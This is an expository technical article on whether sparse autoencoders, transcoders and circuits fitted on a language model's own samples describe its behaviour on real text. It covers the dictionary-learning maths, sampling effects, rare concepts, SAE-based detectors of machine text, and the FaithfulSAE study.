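# Do sparse dictionaries and circuits fitted on a model's own generated text hold on real text?

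## Sparse dictionaries, circuits and the text they are fitted on

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuit analyses are methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. To apply them to a language model, a researcher runs the model on a body of text, records the numbers its layers compute, and fits a simpler description to those numbers. The text is usually web text or the corpus on which the developer trained the model. When that corpus is secret or hard to obtain, the researcher can have the model generate the text instead. It is an open question whether a description fitted this way also holds on real text, meaning text the model did not generate, and there is little direct evidence for any answer.

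### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) follows earlier work in calling this running sum the token's residual stream. The values in a token's vector at a given point in the network are the model's activations at that point.

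Many neurons (units of an MLP) have high values on several unrelated concepts, a trait that researchers call polysemanticity. For this reason, it mostly fails to interpret activations one neuron at a time by looking up the texts on which a neuron has a high value and naming what they have in common.

The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out in its study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The first is that models represent concepts, or features, as directions in the space of activations. The second, called superposition, is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, and because most features are absent from any given token, so their directions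 seldom interfere. If superposition occurs, each feature is a mixture of many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features, so researchers should look for directions rather than individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues find the theory useful but concede that it remains lightly tested.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries they compute

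$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function $\sigma$ that, in the simplest version, sets every negative number to zero. The result $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ far larger than $n$, and almost all of them are zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its entry $f_i(x)$, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

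The set of directions is the dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and its activation on each token, is a latent, though many papers also call these entries "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concept that the model is thought to represent. The distinction matters here because a latent can capture a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or a quirk of the text used for fitting.

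Training adjusts the matrices, the directions and the constants to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of activation and so drives most latents to zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without a sparsity rule of some kind, the decomposition would be uninformative, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reproduce every vector exactly in infinitely many ways. The factor $\|d_i\|_2$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

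The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries of $f(x)$ and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a threshold learned for that latent, and its loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

Templeton and colleagues trained three L1 dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token on average. One latent, of the kind people hope to get from a sparse autoencoder, activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

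### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes the model's state at one point but not how the model gets from one state to the next, and the MLPs make that step hard to describe. Suppose a researcher has one dictionary for an MLP's input and another for its output, and sees on one text that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate a later latent. This measurement does not show whether a latent for English surnames would do the same on another text, because the connection passes through many neurons whose response depends on the whole input. Dunefsky and colleagues give this example and propose transcoders to address the problem.

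A transcoder has the same form as an SAE and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, again with few active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

Putting transcoders in place of the MLPs makes the link between two latents simple. The direct contribution of latent $i$ in an earlier layer to latent $j$ in a later one, at the same token, is

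$$f_i(x) \cdot (d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier latent and $e_j$ the encoder direction of the later one. Only the factor $f_i(x)$ changes with the text. If the dot product is 0.5 and the earlier latent has activation 2, it adds 1 to the input of the later latent; if the earlier latent is inactive it adds nothing. Attention heads, which connect different tokens, need a further term that does depend on the input, and McDougall and colleagues note that the tidy linear form holds when one keeps the attention patterns fixed.

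Circuit analysis uses such contributions to find a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components or latents, and the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on some task. Dunefsky and colleagues start from a latent of interest, compute how much each earlier latent and attention head contributes to it, keep the largest contributors, and repeat the process for each of those. The surviving paths form the circuit. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, presents a related method. It replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder that spans several layers, then uses this "replacement model" to produce a graph of the computation on prompts that the researcher picks.

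*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports Chris Olah's point that a transcoder can predict a network's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. Dunefsky and colleagues call the term $d_i \cdot e_j$ input-invariant, which is true once the transcoder is trained. They identified a latent for Polish and other European surnames in the small model GPT-2 from its weights alone, by listing the vocabulary entries that contribute most to it ("owsky", "zyk", "chenko"). But the transcoder learned its directions from a corpus, so a circuit depends on both that corpus and the prompts used to trace it.

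### The corpus is part of the method

The losses above are for one activation vector. Training minimises their average over very many, and Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, write this out as

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_X}\left[\ell_\theta(X)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the SAE, $\ell_\theta(X)$ for its loss on one activation, and $P_X$ for the distribution of activations. That distribution comes from the model and the text together. Run the same model over different text and $P_X$ changes, although nothing in the model has.

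To see what this does to a dictionary, sort the tokens of the corpus into kinds (legal prose, Python code, Finnish and so on) and let $p_k$ be the share of kind $k$. The average then splits into

$$R(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\, R_k(\theta).$$

A kind of text that never occurs in the fitting text has $p_k = 0$, so the dictionary's errors on it don't add to the average error. Errors on rare kinds of text add little. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in a million, and a latent for it would cut the squared error on those tokens by 50. That latent lowers the average by 0.00005. A latent that cuts the error by only 0.01 on half of all tokens lowers the average by 0.005, a hundred times as much. With a fixed number of latents, training will tend to favour the second.

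In practice, researchers choose the corpus by convenience and custom. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes running the model over the Pile, a large public corpus of mostly web text, saving one layer's activations, and training on 5 to 50 million of these vectors. Ghosh and colleagues stream FineWeb, another web corpus, through the model and take 500 million tokens as their reference amount. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data, and list among their limitations that it included no conversations in the "Human" and "Assistant" format in which people use the model.

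For chat models, McDougall and colleagues first fitted SAEs on text like Gemma's pretraining data, then continued training them on conversations in which each Gemma chat model replied to user prompts from public collections. A good part of one of the main public sets of dictionaries was therefore trained partly on model-generated text.

### Scoring one dictionary and matching two

Three numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, usually computed over tokens $t$ as

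$$1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. The largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

Cross-entropy (CE) loss recovered measures damage to the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, define the score as

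$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

With made-up but plausible losses of 3.0 for the original model, 10.0 when zeros replace the activation and 3.35 when the reconstruction replaces it, the score is 6.65 / 7 = 95%. The model predicts noticeably worse with the reconstruction than before, but the score is still close to 100% because it uses a drastic comparison, deleting the whole activation.

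All three measures are averages over some text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines L0 as an average over inputs from a dataset and the language model's loss as an average over an evaluation dataset. A dictionary's score on the text used to fit it can therefore differ from its score on other text, and a paper that reports only one leaves the other unknown.

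None of these scores can show whether two dictionaries contain the same latents, which requires comparing the latents' directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they must also be paired before they can be compared. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

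A toy example with three latents in each dictionary shows why the pairing has to be one-to-one. The entries are cosine similarities between decoder directions.

| | $b_1$ = (0.96, 0.28, 0) | $b_2$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | $b_3$ = (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ = (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| $a_3$ = (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The best pairing is $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_3$ and $a_3$ with $b_2$, for a total similarity of 2.36. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared if its similarity to its partner is at least 0.7, and an orphan otherwise. So $a_1$ and $a_3$ are shared, and $a_2$, at 0.60, is an orphan. The shared feature ratio, the number of shared latents divided by the size of the dictionary, is 2/3. If we had matched each latent to its nearest neighbour instead, $a_2$ would have scored 0.94 with $b_1$, which is already paired with $a_1$,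 and the dictionaries would have looked nearly identical. In this toy case, one direction in the second dictionary lies between two in the first. This is roughly what happens in feature splitting, where a broad latent in one dictionary appears as several narrower ones in another.

Published ratios of shared latents depend on the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose match both encoder and decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Other researchers match decoder directions alone, a laxer rule that can never give a lower ratio on the same pair of dictionaries. The ratios should also be compared with a baseline, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights already disagree on many latents.

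### Why fit on generated text, and what the practice assumes

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit case for model-sampled text. It trains SAEs on text that each model generated from only the beginning-of-sequence token. Anyone who has a model's weights can apply this method, which is useful because many developers do not disclose their training data (the paper's example is Meta's LLaMA models). Data can also be scarce and expensive in fields such as biology and robotics, where specialised generative models exist. Cho and colleagues also worry that outside text may contain material the model never learned to handle, and that an SAE fitted on it may pick up quirks of the text that have little to do with the model.

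To get from there to the conclusion that dictionaries and circuits fitted on samples describe the model on real text, one needs four premises:

- (a) The model's samples resemble real text.
- (b) That resemblance is enough for the dictionary to learn the features that real text uses.
- (c) A dictionary that reconstructs real-text activations well has found those features.
- (d) Circuits found on samples operate on real text.

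There is a decent theoretical reason for the resemblance in (a). A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so sampling one token after another produces a given text with probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training corpus. A model that reached this minimum would generate text distributed exactly like its training data. No real model does, and developers train chat models further for purposes other than imitating a corpus, so the gap between generated text and training data has to be measured.

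It is harder to say how much resemblance (b) requires. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as data grows, an SAE fitted on a random fraction of the activations learns the same directions as one fitted on all of them, provided that both runs minimise the same average over the same distribution, the averages converge, training comes close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. This guarantee does not carry over when samples replace real text, unless the two distributions match exactly. The premise could still hold, because some features need much less resemblance than the theorem does. For example, the latents that Templeton and colleagues fitted on text alone also responded to images of the same things. The features at risk are those that real text contains and samples seldom do, because their weight $p_k$ in the average is close to zero.

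A dictionary can score well on whatever real text is available and still have the wrong latents, so (c) is false as a matter of logic. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly, in effect by giving each activation its own latent, without being informative. They call the balance of sparsity and accuracy necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Real dictionaries are nowhere near that extreme, so the open question is how often dictionaries that score well on real text also have the right latents.

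Premise (d) can fail even if the dictionary is sound. A circuit is a claim about how the model handles particular prompts, and on real text the model may do the same task through a different circuit, or through the same circuit with additional latents contributing. The contribution formula allows for this because a link between two latents has the same weights on every text but contributes nothing where the earlier latent is inactive.

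## How far a model's own samples stand in for real text

The theoretical argument for premise (a), that a model's samples resemble real text, holds only if the model is perfectly trained, each sample starts from the beginning-of-sequence token alone, and the software draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Researchers often drop the last two conditions for convenience. "Real text" can also mean either the model's pretraining corpus or the text users send it.

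### Starting from nothing and starting from a prompt

When a model starts from the start token alone, it produces a text $x$ with probability $Q(x) = \prod_t Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before $x_t$. When it replies to a prompt $u$ with a reply $r$, the pair has probability $P(u)\,Q(r \mid u)$, where $P(u)$ depends on where the researcher got the prompts and not on the model.

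For deployment text, this is an advantage. In a chat product the users write the prompts (or paste in documents, code and error messages) and the model writes the replies. Statisticians often measure the mismatch between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which is zero when the two are identical. Let $P_{\text{user}}$ be the distribution of prompts in the product and $P_{\text{set}}$ the distribution in the researcher's collection. If the same model replies in both cases with the same sampling settings, then

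$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{user}}\,Q \,\|\, P_{\text{set}}\,Q) = \text{KL}(P_{\text{user}} \,\|\, P_{\text{set}}).$$

The factor $Q(r \mid u)$ cancels inside the logarithm, so all of the mismatch comes from the prompts. The Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionaries use conversations of this kind, in which each chat model replied to public prompts. Those prompts may not match what the users of a particular product type. In longer conversations, each new user message adds its own mismatch.

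There is some evidence that a model's samples resemble its pretraining text more closely when it writes from an empty prompt than when it continues a human document. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares text generated by SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, with the passages closest in meaning from their full pretraining corpora. Each similarity score is divided by the typical score of human writing from outside the corpus, so a score of 1 means the text is as close to the corpus as new human text. The models scored higher when they wrote from an empty string (or, for the instruction-tuned versions, from a request like "Generate a text") than when they continued 1,000-token passages from 1,210 human documents. Davydov and colleagues conclude that unprompted generation mirrors the pretraining distribution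 more directly. The unprompted scores mostly fell as the stretches compared grew from 50 tokens to 500, so long samples resemble the corpus less than short ones do.

The score does not fully support that conclusion, because it is high when each sample lies close to something in the corpus. A model that wrote one popular passage ten thousand times would score very well, but its output would be useless for fitting a dictionary. Premise (a) also requires the samples to cover the corpus in roughly the right proportions.

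### Temperature and truncation

Most generation software can change the model's probabilities before it draws a token. With temperature $T$, the probability $q_i$ of token $i$ becomes

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the model's token probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit as $T$ approaches zero, always takes the likeliest token. Top-p sampling, a form of truncation, samples only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

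Lowering the temperature and using top-p sampling both mainly suppress unlikely tokens. If the most likely token has probability 0.5 and the first word of an unusual topic has probability 0.001, their ratio is 0.002. At $T = 0.7$ the ratio falls to $0.002^{1/0.7} \approx 0.00014$, which makes the unusual topic about 14 times rarer relative to the common continuation. Under top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$, it may well have no chance at all. A concept that only enters text through words excluded this way would be absent from the samples, however many the researcher drew.

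Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, measured one effect of these settings on OLMo-7B Instruct, a chat model whose training data is public. They replaced each word with its part of speech and compressed the result. A higher compression ratio means that the same sentence patterns recur more often. In open-ended generation, the ratio was 5.81 with default sampling, 6.74 at temperature 0.8 and 7.03 with top-p at 0.8. Greedy decoding gave 702.8, probably because it produces the same text every time from a fixed start. When they prompted the model with 100 tokens of pretraining text, greedy decoding gave 5.65. Varied prompts can therefore restore the variety that greedy decoding removes, although a researcher with enough pretraining text for the prompts has little need for generated samples.

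Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation preserves the theoretical argument, but the model sometimes draws a token that no writer would have used there. The rest of the sample then continues a text unlike any in the corpus.

### How much a latent's firing rate can differ

The resemblance matters here because of what it does to latents. Let $P$ now be the distribution of real texts of $n$ tokens and $Q$ that of samples, and let $r_P$ and $r_Q$ be a latent's firing rates, meaning the share of tokens on which it is active under each. The total variation distance $\text{TV}(P, Q)$ is the largest difference in probability that any event can have under the two distributions. Language models of the usual kind read from left to right, so whether a latent is active on a token depends only on the text up to that token, and "the latent is active on token $t$" is one such event. The firing rate is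 an average over these events. Together with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this gives

$$|r_P - r_Q| \;\le\; \text{TV}(P, Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

If the KL divergence were small, every latent would fire about as often on samples as on real text. The trouble is that the divergence grows with length. It splits into one term per token:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\big[\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big].$$

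Each term is the model's excess loss at that position, meaning how much worse it predicts the next token than a perfect predictor would. Nobody knows this number for real text because there is no perfect predictor to compare against. If it were 0.1 nats per token, for example (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), the bound on the difference in firing rates would be 0.5 after 5 tokens and 1 after 20. Two rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative from that point on. After 100 tokens the divergence would be 10 nats and the bound 2.24. A sharper inequality, $\text{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\text{KL}}}$, always stays below 1, but at 10 nats it gives 0.99998, which is no more useful.

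The gap may be small even when the bound is uninformative. Many latents depend on very little of the text, such as whether the current token is a comma, and could fire at nearly the same rate on real and generated text even when the two distributions of whole texts barely overlap. The theory doesn't guarantee this for any particular latent, so one has to measure it.

### Rare concepts

Even if the bound were tight, it would help little with rare concepts, because it limits the difference between a concept's rates in real text and in the samples, and for rare concepts we need a limit on the ratio. If a concept occurs on one in ten million tokens of real text, a total variation distance of 0.001, which would be extremely low, still allows the concept to be completely missing from the samples.

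Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher collects 100 million tokens and that a concept occurs on average once per ten million tokens of real text. If the tokens are real text, the concept turns up 10 times on average, and if its occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-10}$, about 0.005%. If the tokens come from a model that produces the concept ten times less often, it turns up once on average, and the chance of seeing none rises to $e^{-1}$, about 37%. Assuming independence understates this chance, because a rare subject tends to recur within a document once it comes up. If occurrences came in clusters of ten, the model's samples would contain 0.1 clusters on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90%.

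Pretraining does little to prevent this. If we treat each token as a yes-or-no draw for the concept, then producing it ten times too rarely costs the model

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} - p + q = 10^{-7}\,(\ln 10 - 1 + 0.1) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

nats per token, where $p$ is the real rate and $q$ the model's. That is roughly 700,000 times smaller than the 0.1 nats above. A model can therefore be excellent by the usual loss and still be badly off on the rate of a rare concept, in either direction. How often a concept must occur before a dictionary of a given size gives it a latent is a further question, and a handful of occurrences is unlikely to be enough.

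### What samples contain too much and too little of

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) is the largest measurement of what models write when given no subject. Kwon and Zou gave 16 open models 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and "This article presents,", without chat formatting, and collected 256,000 samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. One of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the subject of each sample.

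The samples covered 123 subject categories with at least 50 samples each, but the proportions differed sharply between model families. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, 27.1% of the output was programming and 24.6% was mathematics. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. If all samples were equally long, 100 million tokens from GPT-OSS would include fewer than 50,000 on religion, compared with 4.6 million from DeepSeek.

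Kwon and Zou's result on law is more worrying for interpretability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its samples, the lowest share of the four model families, yet they note that it is not necessarily worse than the others on law benchmarks. They explain that a prompt with a task in it draws out knowledge that an open-ended start leaves unused. A model that can answer legal questions presumably has features for legal concepts, but a corpus of its own samples would seldom activate them. Premise (a) fails here in the way that most harms (b), because the samples lack text that the model can handle.

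These were mostly instruction-tuned or reasoning models, and post-training probably causes part of the skew. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its instruction-tuned version by sampling 50 completions at temperature 1 from each of eight prompts that left the subject open. The instruction-tuned model's choice of topic was much more concentrated in every domain. Chat formatting narrows the output further. When Kwon and Zou put their openings inside a chat template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted.

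Samples can also contain too much of some kinds of text, most clearly duplicated text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three models against their complete training corpora. They drew 10,000 generations of up to 256 tokens for each of four kinds of prompt. The prompts were the start token alone, one common word, an ordinary sentence, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. The last kind, called a prefix attack, is a standard way to make a model reproduce its training data.

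In three of the four combinations of model and corpus, the start token alone produced at least as much near-verbatim copying as the attack did. Copying was scored from 0 to 1 by how much of a matching training document the model reproduced. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.035 with the start token and 0.029 with the attack, while OLMo 3 32B scored 0.025 and 0.009. The attack scored 4 to 57 times higher than ordinary sentences did. Most of the copied text in the samples generated without a prompt was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus.

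Some of this copying is faithful, since the corpus does repeat its licences. But Barmina and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, which favours a model's most likely text, and once a model begins a passage that its corpus repeats verbatim, the rest of the passage is very likely. There could be less copying at temperature 1. When a dictionary is trained on these samples, boilerplate gets a larger weight $p_k$ in the average loss and everything else gets less.

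Generated text can also degenerate into loops. Kwon and Zou found a phrase repeated at least five times in a row in 6.8% of their samples, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Over 96% of these loops ran until the sample hit its maximum length of 4,096 tokens, so a single looping sample can contribute thousands of nearly identical activations to the fitting data. Base models do this too, even with a task in the prompt. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), base models produced loops, near-empty output or similar junk on 2.1% of requests for a story or an explanation in the Gemma family and 8.1% in the Llama family.

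Loops are easy to delete, and short samples avoid many of them. In Kwon and Zou's samples, loops started on average about 3,000 characters in for DeepSeek and over 6,000 for Qwen and GPT-OSS, well past the end of a 256-token sample. Missing topics are harder to fix, because researchers can add only the topics they know are missing.

### Latents that separate human from machine text

Several groups have used SAEs to tell machine text from human text, which gives a rough view of which latents differ between the two. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B over COLING, a public dataset that mixes human documents with the output of many models, from the older T5 and OPT families to GPT-4o. They summed each latent's activations over a document and trained a classifier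 on the totals. To interpret the latents the classifier relied on, they read the texts with the highest values and artificially raised latents to see how Gemma's writing changed.

Layer 16 worked best. Five of its latents separated human from machine text across many subjects and models, and Kuznetsov and colleagues associate them with excessive complexity (latent 3608), assertive claims (4645), wordy introductions (6587), repetition (8264) and formality (14161). These labels are uncertain, since Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, describes 3608 as responding to mathematical expressions and 4645 to keywords about diabetes. The difference between human and machine text also depends on the age of the model that wrote the text, since the two most general latents did worse than chance on text from some older models.

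Some differences between human and generated text in such datasets may come from processing or formatting rather than from who wrote the text. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that many human texts in COLING had spaces before commas, probably because of earlier processing, while GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text. The latents they found to be sensitive to length and punctuation overlapped little with those that mattered most for detection, though the sensitive latents included two that picked out particular model families, 8689 and 14919.

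In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that latent 105150 separated human text from ChatGPT-3.5 text with an AUC of 0.82, so it ranked a random pair of texts, one from each group, correctly 82% of the time. The latent was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, though it could easily have been mistaken for an "AI writing" latent. The researchers had recorded activations only on the last token of each text, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop while the human ones more often ended in a space. An ordinary classifier without an SAE relied on the same cue. Comparing latents on a model's samples and on web text carries the same risk, because the two usually differ in where they were cut off and how they were cleaned.

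The most recent study, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), is larger, using about 610,000 COLING documents for training. Its simplest detector used existing public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and fitted only a logistic regression on each latent's highest activation in a document. With 5% of human documents wrongly flagged, it caught 90.4% of the machine documents in held-out COLING data, compared with 77.9% for a copy of Gemma that the team fine-tuned for the same task.

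That result gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two sets of documents. The probability that the detector flags a document differs between them by 0.904 − 0.05, so the distance is at least about 0.85. This bound applies only to these two sets. The machine-written documents came from many models, most of them replying to prompts, and the Gemma models in COLING are larger than the 2B model the detector uses. Samples that a base model writes from the start token may be closer to its pretraining text, but neither study tested them.

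Not all of the difference between generated and real text is stylistic. The most important latents in the simplest setup responded to features such as HTML attributes and software-licence boilerplate, and Dugan and colleagues suspect that such detectors rely on a document's subject and source. On a second dataset, of academic peer reviews, every classifier they trained was nearly perfect, including one that used only grammar and punctuation features, and they took this as a sign that the dataset was too easy. One latent, which responded to double colons after bold headings, was active in 54,293 reviews from GPT-4o and 11 from humans. Another, which responded to "seem" used to express an opinion, was active in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 machine ones.

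Some of the gap between a model's samples and real text may come from how people usually prompt the model. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that generated text is easy to detect with a default prompt and hard to detect when the prompt asks for another style. Their evidence is that student essays and restaurant-style reviews were the hardest domains, which is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Dugan and colleagues tested this more directly by having a Gemini model rewrite machine-generated documents, with instructions to edit less than 30% of the tokens. A plain request to make the text more human changed the detector's verdict for at most 8.7% of documents. When the request listed the latents that had led to the document's detection, and they repeated the process three times, 60% to 100% of verdicts changed, with under 40% of the tokens edited.

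Models can write text on which these latents behave as they do on human text, but they rarely do so unless someone asks for the right changes. Varying the subjects of the prompts will probably not be enough to fix a fitting corpus built from replies, because the habits these latents detect, such as long introductions, repetition and heavy formatting, appear across subjects. A dictionary fitted on such replies would get many examples of those habits and few of a person writing "it seems to me".

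## Sparse autoencoders trained on a model's own samples

FaithfulSAE (Cho and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics student research workshop, July 2025) appears to be the only published study that fitted dictionaries on a model's own samples and compared them with dictionaries fitted on web text. It used only base models and generated each sample from the start token alone.

### The worry about outside text

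Cho and colleagues suspected that text which is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model, meaning text that was missing from its pretraining data or is too complex for it, causes two known weaknesses of SAEs: SAEs trained with different random seeds disagree, and SAEs can yield plausible latents even for a network with random weights. The paper calls latents that misrepresent the model's activations "fake features". A model's own samples are within its abilities by construction, so dictionaries fitted on them should contain fewer fake features and agree more across seeds.

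Most of the study's measurements cannot detect the opposite fault, in which the dictionary lacks latents for subjects the model can handle but its samples leave out.

It is also unclear whether OOD text should be excluded. Users send deployed models plenty of text unlike anything in pretraining, and what the model computes on that text is still its own computation. A latent active only on such text could be very useful for understanding how the model behaves in use.

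### Models, corpora and settings

Cho and colleagues generated text with eight models: GPT-2 small, three sizes of Pythia (a family of open models with public training data), Gemma 2 2B, and three sizes of LLaMA 3. They used Pythia 6.9B only to check the generated text. For each of the other seven, they trained TopK SAEs on one layer, usually about three-quarters of the way through the model. The SAEs have 12,288 to 18,432 latents, of which 48 to 80 are active on any token. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, or 150 million for LLaMA 3.1 8B, and trained every configuration twice, changing only the random seed (42 and 49).

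They used web text from FineWeb and an uncopyrighted version of the Pile as comparison corpora. For Pythia, they also used three collections of instructions with answers (FLAN, Open-Instruct and Alpaca), which developers normally use to turn a base model into a chat model. They treated this text as naturally out-of-distribution because Pythia had no such tuning. They chose Pythia for this test because its pretraining corpus, the Pile, is public.

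### How much of the vocabulary the samples cover

To check the generated corpora, Cho and colleagues measured the fraction of each model's vocabulary that appears anywhere in the samples and the fraction that appears as a first token (first-token coverage). They also computed a KL divergence between the model's first-token probabilities and the distribution of first tokens it produced. The number of distinct first tokens in the table below is the vocabulary size multiplied by first-token coverage.

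| Model | Tokens generated (millions) | Vocabulary used anywhere | Vocabulary used as first token | Distinct first tokens | KL, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 110.7 | 99.80% | 21.49% | 10,800 | 0.263 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 100.0 | 99.31% | 5.43% | 2,700 | 1.050 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 103.2 | 99.04% | 3.14% | 1,600 | 1.120 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 57.6 | 99.41% | 13.38% | 6,700 | 0.289 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 121.0 | 93.44% | 0.40% | 1,000 | 2.239 |
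| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 110.1 | 95.78% | 8.27% | 10,600 | 0.152 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 110.4 | 96.09% | 9.18% | 11,800 | 0.191 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 180.3 | 98.04% | 10.31% | 13,200 | 0.105 |

The share of vocabulary entries that appear anywhere in the samples is a weak test of whether the samples capture the model's distribution adequately, though the paper takes high coverage as a sign that they do. GPT-2's samples contain about 2,200 tokens per vocabulary entry, and an entry counts as covered even if it appears once instead of thousands of times. Many entries are fragments of words, so a corpus could include all of them without a single sentence about contract law. Even by this lax standard, Gemma's samples miss about 16,800 of its 256,000 entries.

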